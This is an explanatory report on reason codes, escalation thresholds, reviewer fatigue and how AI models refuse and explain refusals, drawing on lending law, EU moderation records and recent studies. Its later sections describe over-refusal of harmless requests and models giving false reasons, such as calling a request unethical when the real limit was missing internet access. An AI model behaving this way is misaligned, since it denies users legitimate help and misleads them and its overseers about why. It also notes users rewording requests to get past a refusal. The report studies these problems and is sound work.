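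CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew during a review, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the regulation itself, so a lender still breaks the rule if it explains a model's decision by ticking the nearest box. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the core changes in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programs.

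A May 2026 rule removed denial reasons from the small-business lending data that lenders must report, so regulators will collect less data on denials than they had planned, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or account and give them a way to correct mistakes. A customer can then see and dispute a wrong income figure, an error that a form listing only "income" as the reason would not reveal.

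### Europe's public record of moderation decisions

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a "statement of reasons" for each restriction. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarizes it, the statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge the decision. The platform sends the statement to the user and a version without personal data to the European Commission's Transparency Database. The database leaves out the moderated content, so outsiders can't check a code against the post it describes.

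*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. In 99.8% of them, the platform cited its own terms of service rather than the law. Some of these statements were still specific. Google Shopping gave "promotional overlay on image" as the ground in 37% of its terms violations, so sellers could tell what to remove. Facebook, however, cited section 3.2 of its terms every time.

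The field for the facts of the case is mandatory, but platforms mostly filled it with stock text. Google Shopping used the same paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, though it gave useful detail in the field for the ground of the decision. TikTok used a standard sentence in 98.5% of its statements, saying only that the decision followed an investigation on the platform's own initiative. AliExpress was more helpful, telling one seller, for example, that the product's brand name had been selected incorrectly.

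Every statement must also have a category from a fixed list. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. On five of the eight, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which covers matters as different as nudity, age limits and language requirements. Platforms could add a keyword to be more precise. YouTube did so in about 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other", because the company had not finished matching its own rules to the list.

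Platforms continued to use broad reason codes after the Commission revised the reporting rules in 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, studied 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed for the second half of that year. Snapchat put 93% of its statements under "other violation" of its terms.

A platform might choose the broad category to save effort or limit its legal risk, but the list also encourages this choice. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the catch-all has subcategories for nudity and age limits, which overlap with more specific categories. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so two categories often apply and the platform has no rule for choosing between them. Other decisions have no good match on the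 list, which lacks a category for a seller who fails an identity check, for instance.

Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort the policies of 31 services into the 17 categories. The model used the catch-all for 21.4% of its assignments, more than any other category. Because it had no legal risk to avoid, this suggests a problem with the design of the categories, but the evidence is weak. In a test sample, a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the model's specific labels. The overlap in the published list is better evidence of a design problem.

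### Automation, and similar cases with different codes

TikTok marked 92% of its early statements as fully automated and 91% in late 2025, while X marked none at first and almost none later. These figures partly reflect how each company fills in the form. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) found that X's claim to moderate only by hand contradicts its own transparency reports, which mention automated tools. Facebook reported elsewhere that automation had removed 46.7 million items in about five months of 2023, or 94% of the total, but it marked none of its statements in the database as fully automated. The two records agree only if Facebook counts "partially" and "fully" automated decisions together.

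Platforms use different codes for posts that break both the law and their terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest report them as breaches of terms. Snapchat does too, but marks in an extra field that the content was also illegal, which it did in 28.9% of cases. X files statements only for illegal content. A chart of "illegal posts by platform" would therefore mostly compare how platforms code posts. X also labeled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements in late 2025 as concerning synthetic media, the category for AI-generated content. The code is valid, but it's hard to believe that X restricted almost no ordinary text.

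Some decisions never reach the database, and this gap is visible only when the database is compared with the platforms' own transparency reports. In its report for the second half of 2025, YouTube counted 29.95 million actions that it took against user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database had 0.17 million. X reported 20.87 million such actions and filed no statements for them. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from these records whether the cause was an error, a different way of counting or a different reading of the law.

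### What appeals show about the first decision

Appeals offer another test when a code is too vague to check. The platform reviews the case again, and the *reversal rate* is the share of appeals in which it changes its decision. Many reversals under one code suggest that the rule or classifier behind it needs work. But a reversal does not always mean the first decision was a mistake, because the customer may have sent a receipt that the first reviewer never had, or a manager may have made an exception.

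The reversal rate is also not the error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *r* the share of correctly refused people who do. If reviewers always decide correctly,

reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

Suppose a platform makes 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. If 30% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 5% of the others do, it receives 30 good appeals and 45 bad ones. The reversal rate is 40%, four times the true error rate of 10%. If the platform then replaces its explanations with stock text, fewer people may realize that they have a case. If only 10% of the wrongly refused people now appeal, and still 5% of the others, the reversal rate drops to 18%. The platform has made as many mistakes as before and corrected 20 fewer of them, even though the lower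 reversal rate looks like an improvement.

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially if they see only the original code and a short summary. Appeals from people whose posts were removed can uncover errors only in flagged content, so they don't reveal the harmful posts that stayed up. Facebook reported that 96% of the content its automated moderation flagged broke the rules, but that the system caught only 52% of all rule-breaking content. Lenders have a similar problem, since nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received.

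Reversal rates also depend on how a company counts appeals. The transparency reports have a separate outcome for appeals that end without a decision, for example because the user withdrew. If 100 people appeal, 20 withdraw and 24 win, the reversal rate is 24% of all appeals or 30% of decided ones. Pinterest was the only one of the eight platforms to report partial reversals, at 0.5%, but the others may have counted them differently. Companies could measure quality better by having reviewers who don't know the first decision judge a random sample of all cases, including those that the system allowed and those that nobody appealed.

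### What carries over to AI systems

An AI agent that must choose from a fixed list will also be prone to pick the nearest available code, even when it doesn't fit. Regulation B requires lenders to write in the real reason when the form doesn't list it. Ranucci and colleagues propose a second mandatory field for the kind of rule applied, such as harm, commercial terms, procedure or eligibility. The shop's agent could then record an expired return window as procedure instead of having to fit it into a list of harms.

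To test a reason code, the shop could show a reviewer only the code and the message to the customer, and ask what the customer should do next. If the reviewer can't tell, the code is too broad. Checking that a code is on the list is not enough, since Facebook's "section 3.2" and X's "synthetic media" would both pass. The shop should also compare its codes with a separate record, such as the payment system's log, as researchers did with the platforms' two sets of figures.

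Regulation B's rule for decisions with several stages fits AI systems well. If a classifier blocks a request, the recorded reason should come from the classifier, and if a manager refuses a refund request that the agent escalated, it should come from the manager. But when a language model declines in its own words, its reason is harder to verify than a lender's, because anyone with access to a lender's scorecard can recalculate the reasons from its points and the model has no such scorecard.

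The largest difference is how final the decision is. A denied applicant usually has to apply again or find another lender, so the reason has to be good enough to act on weeks later. A user refused by a chatbot can reword the request within seconds. Unlike five loan denials, which are separate applications, five refusals in a log may therefore be one person retrying the same request. If the sixth attempt works, the user has in effect reversed the refusal without any human review. That could mean the first refusals were mistakes or that the user found a way around a safeguard, and a detailed reason would have helped the user in either case.

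A refused refund is closer to a denied loan, because rewording the request will not help once the return window has closed. The same applies when an AI system helps decide who gets a job or a benefit. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Lenders mostly write their codes after deciding, while an agent's code may determine what happens next. Incomplete applications are the exception. If a lender lacks information that the applicant could supply, it can deny the application as incomplete or send a notice asking for what is missing. If it already has enough information to decide, it may do so, but it can't then give "incomplete application" as the reason for a denial. The shop could adopt the same rule for its agent, so that the agent never gives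 `ORDER_NOT_IDENTIFIED` as the code when it refused for another reason.

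## The theory of when to act, ask or send a case to a person

An agent that can't tell whether a refund claim is valid has four options: pay it, refuse it, ask the customer a question or hand the case to a manager. Each option has a downside, and decision theory usually recommends the one with the lowest expected loss, meaning the average loss over many similar cases. The calculation is simple if the manager is always available and right, but queues and tired reviewers can change the answer a great deal.

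### Chow's rule and the escalation threshold

In 1957 C. K. Chow studied machines that recognize characters and can reject an unclear one instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's later rule for a choice between two labels. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the machine should pick a label only when the probability that it is right exceeds 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2 the cutoff is 0.8, so the machine picks the same label whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

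DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply this reasoning to agents. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × cost of an error, while escalating always costs one review. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

cost of review < (1 − *p*) × cost of error,

which rearranges to

*p* < 1 − (cost of review / cost of error).

Suppose a review costs the shop $4 and a wrong decision costs $40. The confidence threshold for acting alone is 1 − 4/40, or 90%. If the agent is 85% sure, acting costs $6 on average, so a $4 review by the manager is cheaper. At 95%, acting costs $2 on average, so the agent should decide alone. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If errors cost $400 and reviews still cost $4, it rises to 99%.

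The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. In practice, paying an invalid claim might lose the shop $40, while refusing a valid one might lose a customer worth $100. If *v* is the probability that the claim is valid, paying costs 40 × (1 − *v*) on average and refusing costs 100 × *v*. If a review costs $4, the agent should pay when *v* is above 90%, refuse when it is below 4%, and escalate in between. Being 92% sure is therefore enough for the agent to pay a claim, but not to refuse one without asking the manager.

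The agent may also be able to learn more before it decides. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, simulated a small model that can pass a problem to a stronger one partway through its answer. Under a rule that compared only handing over now with finishing alone, the model escalated 68% of problems, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. Under a rule that also allowed for what the model might learn from its next steps, it escalated 40%, and 96.0% were right. The shop's agent should likewise check the delivery record before it calls the manager, if the check takes little effort.

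### What overconfidence costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if an agent's confidence is always too high by the same amount, its effective threshold drops by that amount. An agent that is 10 points overconfident reports 90% when it is right 80% of the time. The shop has set the threshold at 90%, so the agent acts on cases where its chance of being right is only 80%. Errors cost an average of $8 per case at that level, twice the price of a review. On 100 cases where the agent's chance of being right is 85%, the shop loses $600 on average, instead of the $400 that reviews would have cost.

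Underconfidence wastes money too. An agent that is 10 points underconfident never reports more than 90% confidence, so it escalates almost every case. When it is actually 98% likely to be right, the shop pays $4 for a review to avoid an expected loss of 80 cents.

The shop could correct a constant bias by moving the cutoff, but one model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested was biased in different directions on different tasks. Models also apply different thresholds when they aren't given one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as a language model's always are. A better approach is to group past cases by type and by the confidence the agent reported, then put the share it got right in each group into the formula.

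According to Shaikh, the extra cost per case at the cost-minimizing threshold is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated probability and the best available one. With $40 errors and an average gap of 5 points, the shop loses no more than $2 per case. A low average can still include expensive cases. In another simulation, Shaikh made some of the problems that the small model would get wrong look exactly like ones it would get right. When 30% of the failures were disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%, although just as many problems needed help. No cutoff can separate cases that look identical to the agent, so the shop would need evidence from elsewhere, such as payment records or a random audit.

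### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a customer wants a refund for "the lamp" and the account shows two. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the customer means the newer one, and refunding the wrong lamp would cost $40. Acting on the likelier reading has an expected cost of 0.3 × $40, or $12. If asking takes time and causes annoyance worth $2 in total, and the answer will identify the lamp, the agent should ask. It should act without asking only if it is more than 95% sure, because at 95% the expected cost of acting is 0.05 × $40, or $2, the same as asking. Escalating would not help, because a manager doesn't know which lamp the customer means either.

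Decision theorists have called this benefit the *value of information* since the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now. The agent should ask the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking, and should stop when no question is worth its cost. The lamp question is worth $12, or $10 after the cost of asking. If one customer in ten names the wrong lamp, the agent still loses $4 on average after hearing the answer. The question's value then falls to $8, which is still more than the $2 it costs to ask.

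A question is worthless if every answer leads to the same action. If the return window has closed for both lamps, the agent will refuse a refund whichever one the customer means. Asking which one would save the shop nothing, even though the answer would remove all doubt. A question can also change the agent's beliefs without changing its decision. Suppose the agent asks whether the lamp was a gift, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. "Yes" would raise the probability that the customer means the newer lamp to 80%, and "no" would lower it to 60%. The agent would refund the newer lamp in both cases, at an expected cost of $8 after "yes" and $16 after "no". The average is $12, the same as before the question.

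For this reason, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object to choosing questions by how much uncertainty they remove, a method that would rate the question about the two expired lamps highly. They also allow for users who correct the agent afterwards, which earlier work on clarification mostly ignored. For example, the agent could write that it is about to refund the newer lamp and ask the customer to reply if this is wrong. If fixing a mistake costs $3, the expected cost of acting is 0.3 × $3, or 90 cents, so the $2 question is no longer worth asking. When mistakes were easy to correct in their tests, asking often had no advantage over acting and being corrected. This reasoning does not apply to a payment that the shop can't get back.

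A fixed confidence cutoff can't adjust to the stakes in this way. Dong and colleagues had agents guess an animal for 1 point or diagnose a disease for 10. If asking a question lost the agent 0.05 points but was sure to reveal the correct answer, the agent should stop asking at 95% confidence for the animal but only at 99.5% for the disease. Across these and two other tasks, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method equaled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their own method on household tasks with simulated users. It satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and used roughly a fifth as many questions.

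Both methods rely on a language model to estimate how likely each reading is and what the user would reply, so poor calibration affects them too. They also look only one question ahead. If a refund needs both an order number and a photo, neither answer alone would change the decision, so an agent that values each question separately might ask for neither.

### Sending a case to whoever is likelier to be right

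The 90% threshold treats the manager as infallible. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju build this in by counting the human's preference as the correct answer. If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, a mistake can also follow an escalation, and Shaikh's version of the threshold becomes

*q* − (cost of review / cost of error).

Shaikh derived this formula for handing work to a stronger model, but the same algebra applies when the work goes to a person. With a manager who is right 95% of the time, the shop's threshold falls from 90% to 85%.

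Reviewers are also better at some cases than at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which a model takes the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account when it decides what to pass on. In the paper's example, a model is unreliable at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide itself. Chow's fixed rejection cost is the special case in which the reviewer performs equally well on everything.

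*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that when all errors cost the same and review is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. The shop pays for reviews, so it should defer only when the manager's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than 4/40, or 10 percentage points. The figures below are invented.

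| Claim | Agent right | Manager right | Error cost saved by review | Cheaper choice | Choice under the 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breakage | 96% | 99% | $1.20 | Agent | Agent |
| Handwritten receipt | 80% | 96% | $6.40 | Manager | Manager |
| Photo that may be fake | 80% | 78% | −$0.80 | Agent | Manager |

The agent is equally unsure about the receipt and the photo, but only the receipt is worth sending to the manager. For the photo, the shop would do better to ask for the lamp back than to rely on the agent or the manager.

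Mozannar and Sontag explain why training the agent as usual and then comparing its estimated accuracy with the manager's can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the data contain a large group of cases that the expert judges perfectly and a smaller group with a simple pattern. A model trained to fit both groups fits neither. Training the model together with the deferral rule allows it to leave the large group to the expert and get the small one right.

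Learning to defer can also affect fairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if the reviewer is biased against some group, a less biased model should keep more of that group's cases. Checking for this means comparing the model's and the reviewer's decisions on the same kinds of cases against an independent answer. Escalation logs contain managers' decisions only on the cases that the agent handed over, so the shop would also have to give managers some cases that the agent would normally handle itself.

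### Forbidden requests need a separate rule

The agent must refuse the request for another customer's address even if it is 99% sure who is asking and what they want. If a model's only options are to act or escalate, setting a huge penalty for wrongful disclosure won't make the agent refuse. As the penalty rises, the confidence required to act approaches 100%, so the agent would escalate every such request and managers would spend their time on requests that they also have to decline. Adding refusal as an option that depends on an estimated probability is also risky, because the customer could shift the estimate with a convincing story about a lost parcel.

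The agent should therefore check the policy first and apply the threshold only to decisions it is allowed to make. If the policy forbids the action, the agent refuses. If the action exceeds the agent's authority, as the $400 refund does, the agent escalates even if it is sure that the claim is valid. Checking the policy first also keeps the reason codes accurate, because the agent never uses `AMOUNT_ABOVE_LIMIT` when it is merely unsure.

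Doubt about whether a rule applies is still ordinary uncertainty. For example, a customer who sent a lamp as a gift might ask which delivery address she entered. The address could count as her own order information or as the recipient's personal data, and someone who can interpret the policy should decide. If the same doubt recurs, the shop should clarify the rule, because no threshold can correct a policy that forbids the wrong thing.

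### When the queue fills up

A flat $4 per review leaves out the other customers who are waiting. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 cases an hour on average, the cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around one minute. In the standard queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

1 / (60 − arrivals per hour).

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Cases that take over 15 minutes |
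|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | Under 0.1% |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes | 5% |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 47% |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 78% |

Going from 48 to 57 arrivals adds 19% to the number of cases and makes the average case take four times as long. At 60, the queue keeps growing, so there is no stable average. The last column assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. That column matters for requests with a deadline, such as canceling an order that leaves the warehouse in 15 minutes.

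The cost of escalating should include the delay. At 48 arrivals an hour, one more case adds about 25 minutes to customers' total waiting time, including the wait for that case. At 57, it adds about 400 minutes. If the shop values a minute of waiting at 2 cents, the full cost of a review is $4.50 at the lower load and $12 at the higher one. If an error costs $40, the confidence an agent needs to act alone therefore falls from 89% to 70%. An agent that is 80% sure should escalate at the lower load and act alone at the higher one.

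Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem for social media, where Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly send a post to a person if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits. Their rule instead sends it only if the expected loss from relying on the AI exceeds the delay that review would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that the rule works when arrivals and staffing change, and in simulations it did much better than rules that ignore the queue. They assume that reviewers always judge correctly.

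*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, ties the choice of what to escalate to the number of people on duty. It counts an escalation as too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone without the cost growing. If no reviewer can respond in that time, the system must treat the action as denied. That would be the wrong default for a customer's request to cancel an order, so a shop should choose a default for each type of action.

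Capping reviewers' hours protects them from overload, but it also limits how many cases they can review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that when demand keeps growing under such a cap, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of cases admitted to review keeps falling. Suppose today's cases exactly fill the reviewers' eight-hour day and demand grows by 20% a year. After four years the reviewers can take only 48% of the work, so someone has to decide in advance what happens to the other 52%.

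*Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI assistance can reduce the average human time per task and still increase the average wait. This can happen when most cases get quicker but a few get much slower. Suppose every case takes a reviewer exactly one minute and 48 arrive at random each hour, so the average wait before review is 2 minutes. With AI drafts, 95% of cases take half a minute, but 5% take 8 minutes because the reviewer has to undo a bad draft. The average work per case falls from 60 to 52.5 seconds, but the average wait rises to about 4.6 minutes because the long cases hold up those behind them.

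Congestion can also lower the quality of review. *Queue & AI* points out that every extra minute spent checking one draft delays all the waiting tasks, so a sensible reviewer under pressure may check each draft less carefully.

### When reviewers tire

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated approval fatigue for an agent that runs commands and edits files. Turan wrote 125 test actions, most of them deliberately difficult, and labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. Actions whose score reached a cutoff went to a simulated reviewer. The penalty for letting through an action that should be blocked was 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. With a reviewer who never made mistakes, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

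Turan then let the reviewer tire. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, catches 80% of dangerous ones by the 35th, and catches only 20% from the 65th on. Dangerous actions can now get through in two ways: the agent runs them without asking, or the tired reviewer approves them.

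| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating less cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity while still escalating everything cuts it to 39%, and doing both cuts it to 22%. A company with overloaded reviewers should therefore consider hiring or shorter shifts as well as a different threshold.

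These numbers come from a simulation, not from measurements of people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the benefit of escalating less follows directly from that assumption. With a capacity of 25 and all 125 actions escalated, the simulated reviewer spends about half the session at the 20% floor. The reviewer takes no breaks and gets as tired from 125 reviews over a week as over an hour. On the other hand, a fresh reviewer in the model never makes a mistake, so Turan regards the shares that get through as lower bounds.

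The best escalation rate could depend heavily on how a reviewer's accuracy changes as workload grows. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They assume that accuracy first improves as the reviewer warms up and then declines. In their three example curves, accuracy levels off at 50%, 60% or 70%. With a floor that high, a tired reviewer would still catch many dangerous actions, and the safest rate would probably be closer to full escalation. Zhang and colleagues also simulated their reviewers. Their system counts only the cases a person handles as workload, and it keeps the share sent to people between a lower and an upper limit.

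Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky, using a language model to play a cautious character, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. The pragmatic character called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Some of this disagreement comes from the prompts, which gave the characters different attitudes, so real managers might agree more or less. But if managers do disagree about when to make an exception, "the probability of being right" has no single value for those cases. The shop would have to settle its policy on exceptions before it could set a meaningful threshold.

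A system could also track a reviewer's accuracy instead of assuming how it changes. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trained a deferral rule that learns how a person's accuracy usually changes during a session and adjusts to their recent results. They tested it on the recorded answers of three people who each labeled 200 images. Compared with a rule that assumed constant accuracy, it raised the combined accuracy of model and person by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be chance. In their simulations, nearly all of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern, but recent results mattered more when the person departed from it.

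A system that routes cases by reviewers' accuracy gets results only for the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a reviewer who seems tired, it has no data to show when they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still sending one occasionally. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for routing.

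## Tests of how models refuse and what reasons they give

A manager can read one refusal and judge whether it was right, clear and polite, but comparing thousands requires fixed categories and a check that different people, or a model, apply them in the same way. The test cases must also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Action, rationale and wording

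Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and coded all 3,200 responses. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety test, and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. The prompts cover 14 categories of harm, such as violent crimes, hate and self-harm.

The coding scheme has three layers: action, rationale and wording. The last two apply only to responses that deliver none of what the user asked for. Such a response may say that the model lacks the ability, that its own rules forbid the request (policy) or that the request is wrong (ethics), or it may give no reason. The wording layer covers features such as an apology, a criticism or an offer of something else.

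A reply gives a policy reason when it attributes the refusal to the shop's rules, as in "I'm not allowed to share addresses." It gives an ethical reason when it criticizes the customer, as in "Looking up someone's address is an invasion of privacy."

| Layer | Results |
|---|---|
| Action, all responses | None of the request 77%; all of it 17%; part of it 4%; blocked by a safety filter 2% |
| Rationale, refusals only | Ethics 70%; no reason 23%; policy 6%; lack of ability 1% |
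| Wording, refusals only | Explicit refusal 90%; alternative offered 55%; alternative carried out 39% |

The results behind these averages vary widely by topic and model. Models declined 95% of the prompts about violent crimes but only 47% of those seeking specialized advice. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. A company that switched from one to the other would see very different reason statistics even if its users' requests stayed the same.

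OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to 0–4%, and other signs of warmth did not consistently replace the apologies. The models showed the most sympathy in refusals about suicide and self-harm, but around 40% of those refusals still described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues contrast this with clinical guidance, which recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. Some replies they coded as sympathetic also implied that the user was mentally ill.

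Two researchers coded 100 responses independently. They agreed on every action and every rationale, and their average kappa for wording was 0.953. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. On the 100 test responses, it matched the final human labels for 95% of actions (κ = 0.857), and on the 77 refusals among them, it matched 93.5% of rationales (κ = 0.860). It was worse at recognizing whether a refusal had actually provided an alternative (83.1%, κ = 0.605), so the 39% in the table is less certain than the 70%. People judged that 20 refusals presented an alternative as morally better, but a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, identified only 6 of them.

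The results held up when the researchers repeated the test with 13 of the models and a partly different set of prompts. But all of the main prompts were harmful, so the study can't measure over-refusal. This probably also explains why lack of ability was so rarely a reason for refusing, since the prompts tested models' willingness to help rather than their ability. The shop's agent will more often decline because a return window has closed or a tool has failed. The shop could reuse the three layers, but it would need its own list of rationales and should expect very different percentages.

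### When the stated reason is wrong

To check whether a model's stated reason is true, researchers need another source of information about what the model could do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) could do this in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* because they studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot whose public settings show that it had no internet access and could not run code.

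Researchers found 450 conversations, among 11,429 about Python programming, in which the user seemed to expect an ability that the chatbot lacked. Only 138 of these (31%) contained an explicit refusal such as "I cannot browse the internet". The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases like this, so they missed indirect ones. The refusal rate was 63% when users wanted an image or other non-text output, but 25% when the request required internet access. A likely reason is that a text-only model can invent the contents of a web page more easily than it can fake a picture.

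Some of the reasons the model gave were wrong. When one user wanted to collect data from a website automatically, the model declined because this was "unethical and against the policies of OpenAI". O'Brien and colleagues consider this reason incorrect because the actual limit was the missing internet connection. In another conversation, the model said that it couldn't run the code for a probability question and that the calculation was too complex to do by hand, but it gave an answer when the user insisted on an approximation. The study doesn't report how many of the 138 refusals gave a false reason.

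A wrong reason for a refusal can lead users to the wrong remedy. Some users who learned that the chatbot couldn't open a web page pasted in the text, but a user who is told that the project is unethical may abandon it or start an argument.

The reason for the refusal can't be determined from the chatbot's settings. The chatbot could have written a general data-collection program without going online, so its training may really have steered it away from the topic. Finding the cause of a refusal takes an experiment, although knowing what a model can't do is enough to reject a false claim about its abilities.

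In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers held a piece of reasoning fixed, the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less, which shows that the reasoning influences the outcome. In models trained to imitate a larger one, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. The explanation the model gives in its reply may not mention that sentence.

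Outsiders can also test refusals by changing the instructions a model receives. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models prompts about biological research. AI judges assigned the same reason code, for safety policy, to 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models. On a smaller set of prompts, the researchers varied the general instructions that come before the user's request. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models tested, but by 27 to 87 points for the others. This fits the researchers' view that Anthropic's refusals depend on the whole service through which users reach the model, not just on the model. But a model that had learned to ignore such instructions could produce the same pattern, so the experiment narrows the possible causes but doesn't identify which one is responsible.

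Another paper titled *RefusalBench*, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), tested whether models choose the right code. It started with questions that models could answer from supplied documents, then introduced a particular flaw, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false assumption in the question, so that the correct code was known. The model had to answer or return one of six codes, and a refusal counted as correct only if the code matched the flaw.

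With one document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was right in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best score for any model was 47.4%. GPT-4o's results show that noticing a problem and identifying it are separate skills. In the single-document test, it failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions and chose the right category only 54.1% of the time. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a high score for refusing when necessary is not evidence that the reason codes are right.

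The shop should therefore save the agent's explanation as a *stated reason*, separately from the cause. For example, if the log contains 200 refusals with the code `RETURN_WINDOW_CLOSED`, the manager might conclude that the window is too short, even though the agent has been confusing the order date with the delivery date. Comparing the codes with the order records would reveal the agent's mistake. If no rule or classifier left its own record, the shop should mark the cause "unknown" until an experiment identifies it.

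### Refusing harmless requests

Early tests of over-refusal used prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest (2024) had 250 of them, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench used 80,000 and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Brahman and colleagues (2024) looked beyond unsafe requests to others that a model shouldn't simply carry out, such as incomplete ones. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), by von Recum and colleagues, sorted refusals into 16 categories and separated limits on ability from policy decisions. The refusal to collect website data shows why that distinction is useful, since the model gave a policy reason for not doing something it was unable to do.

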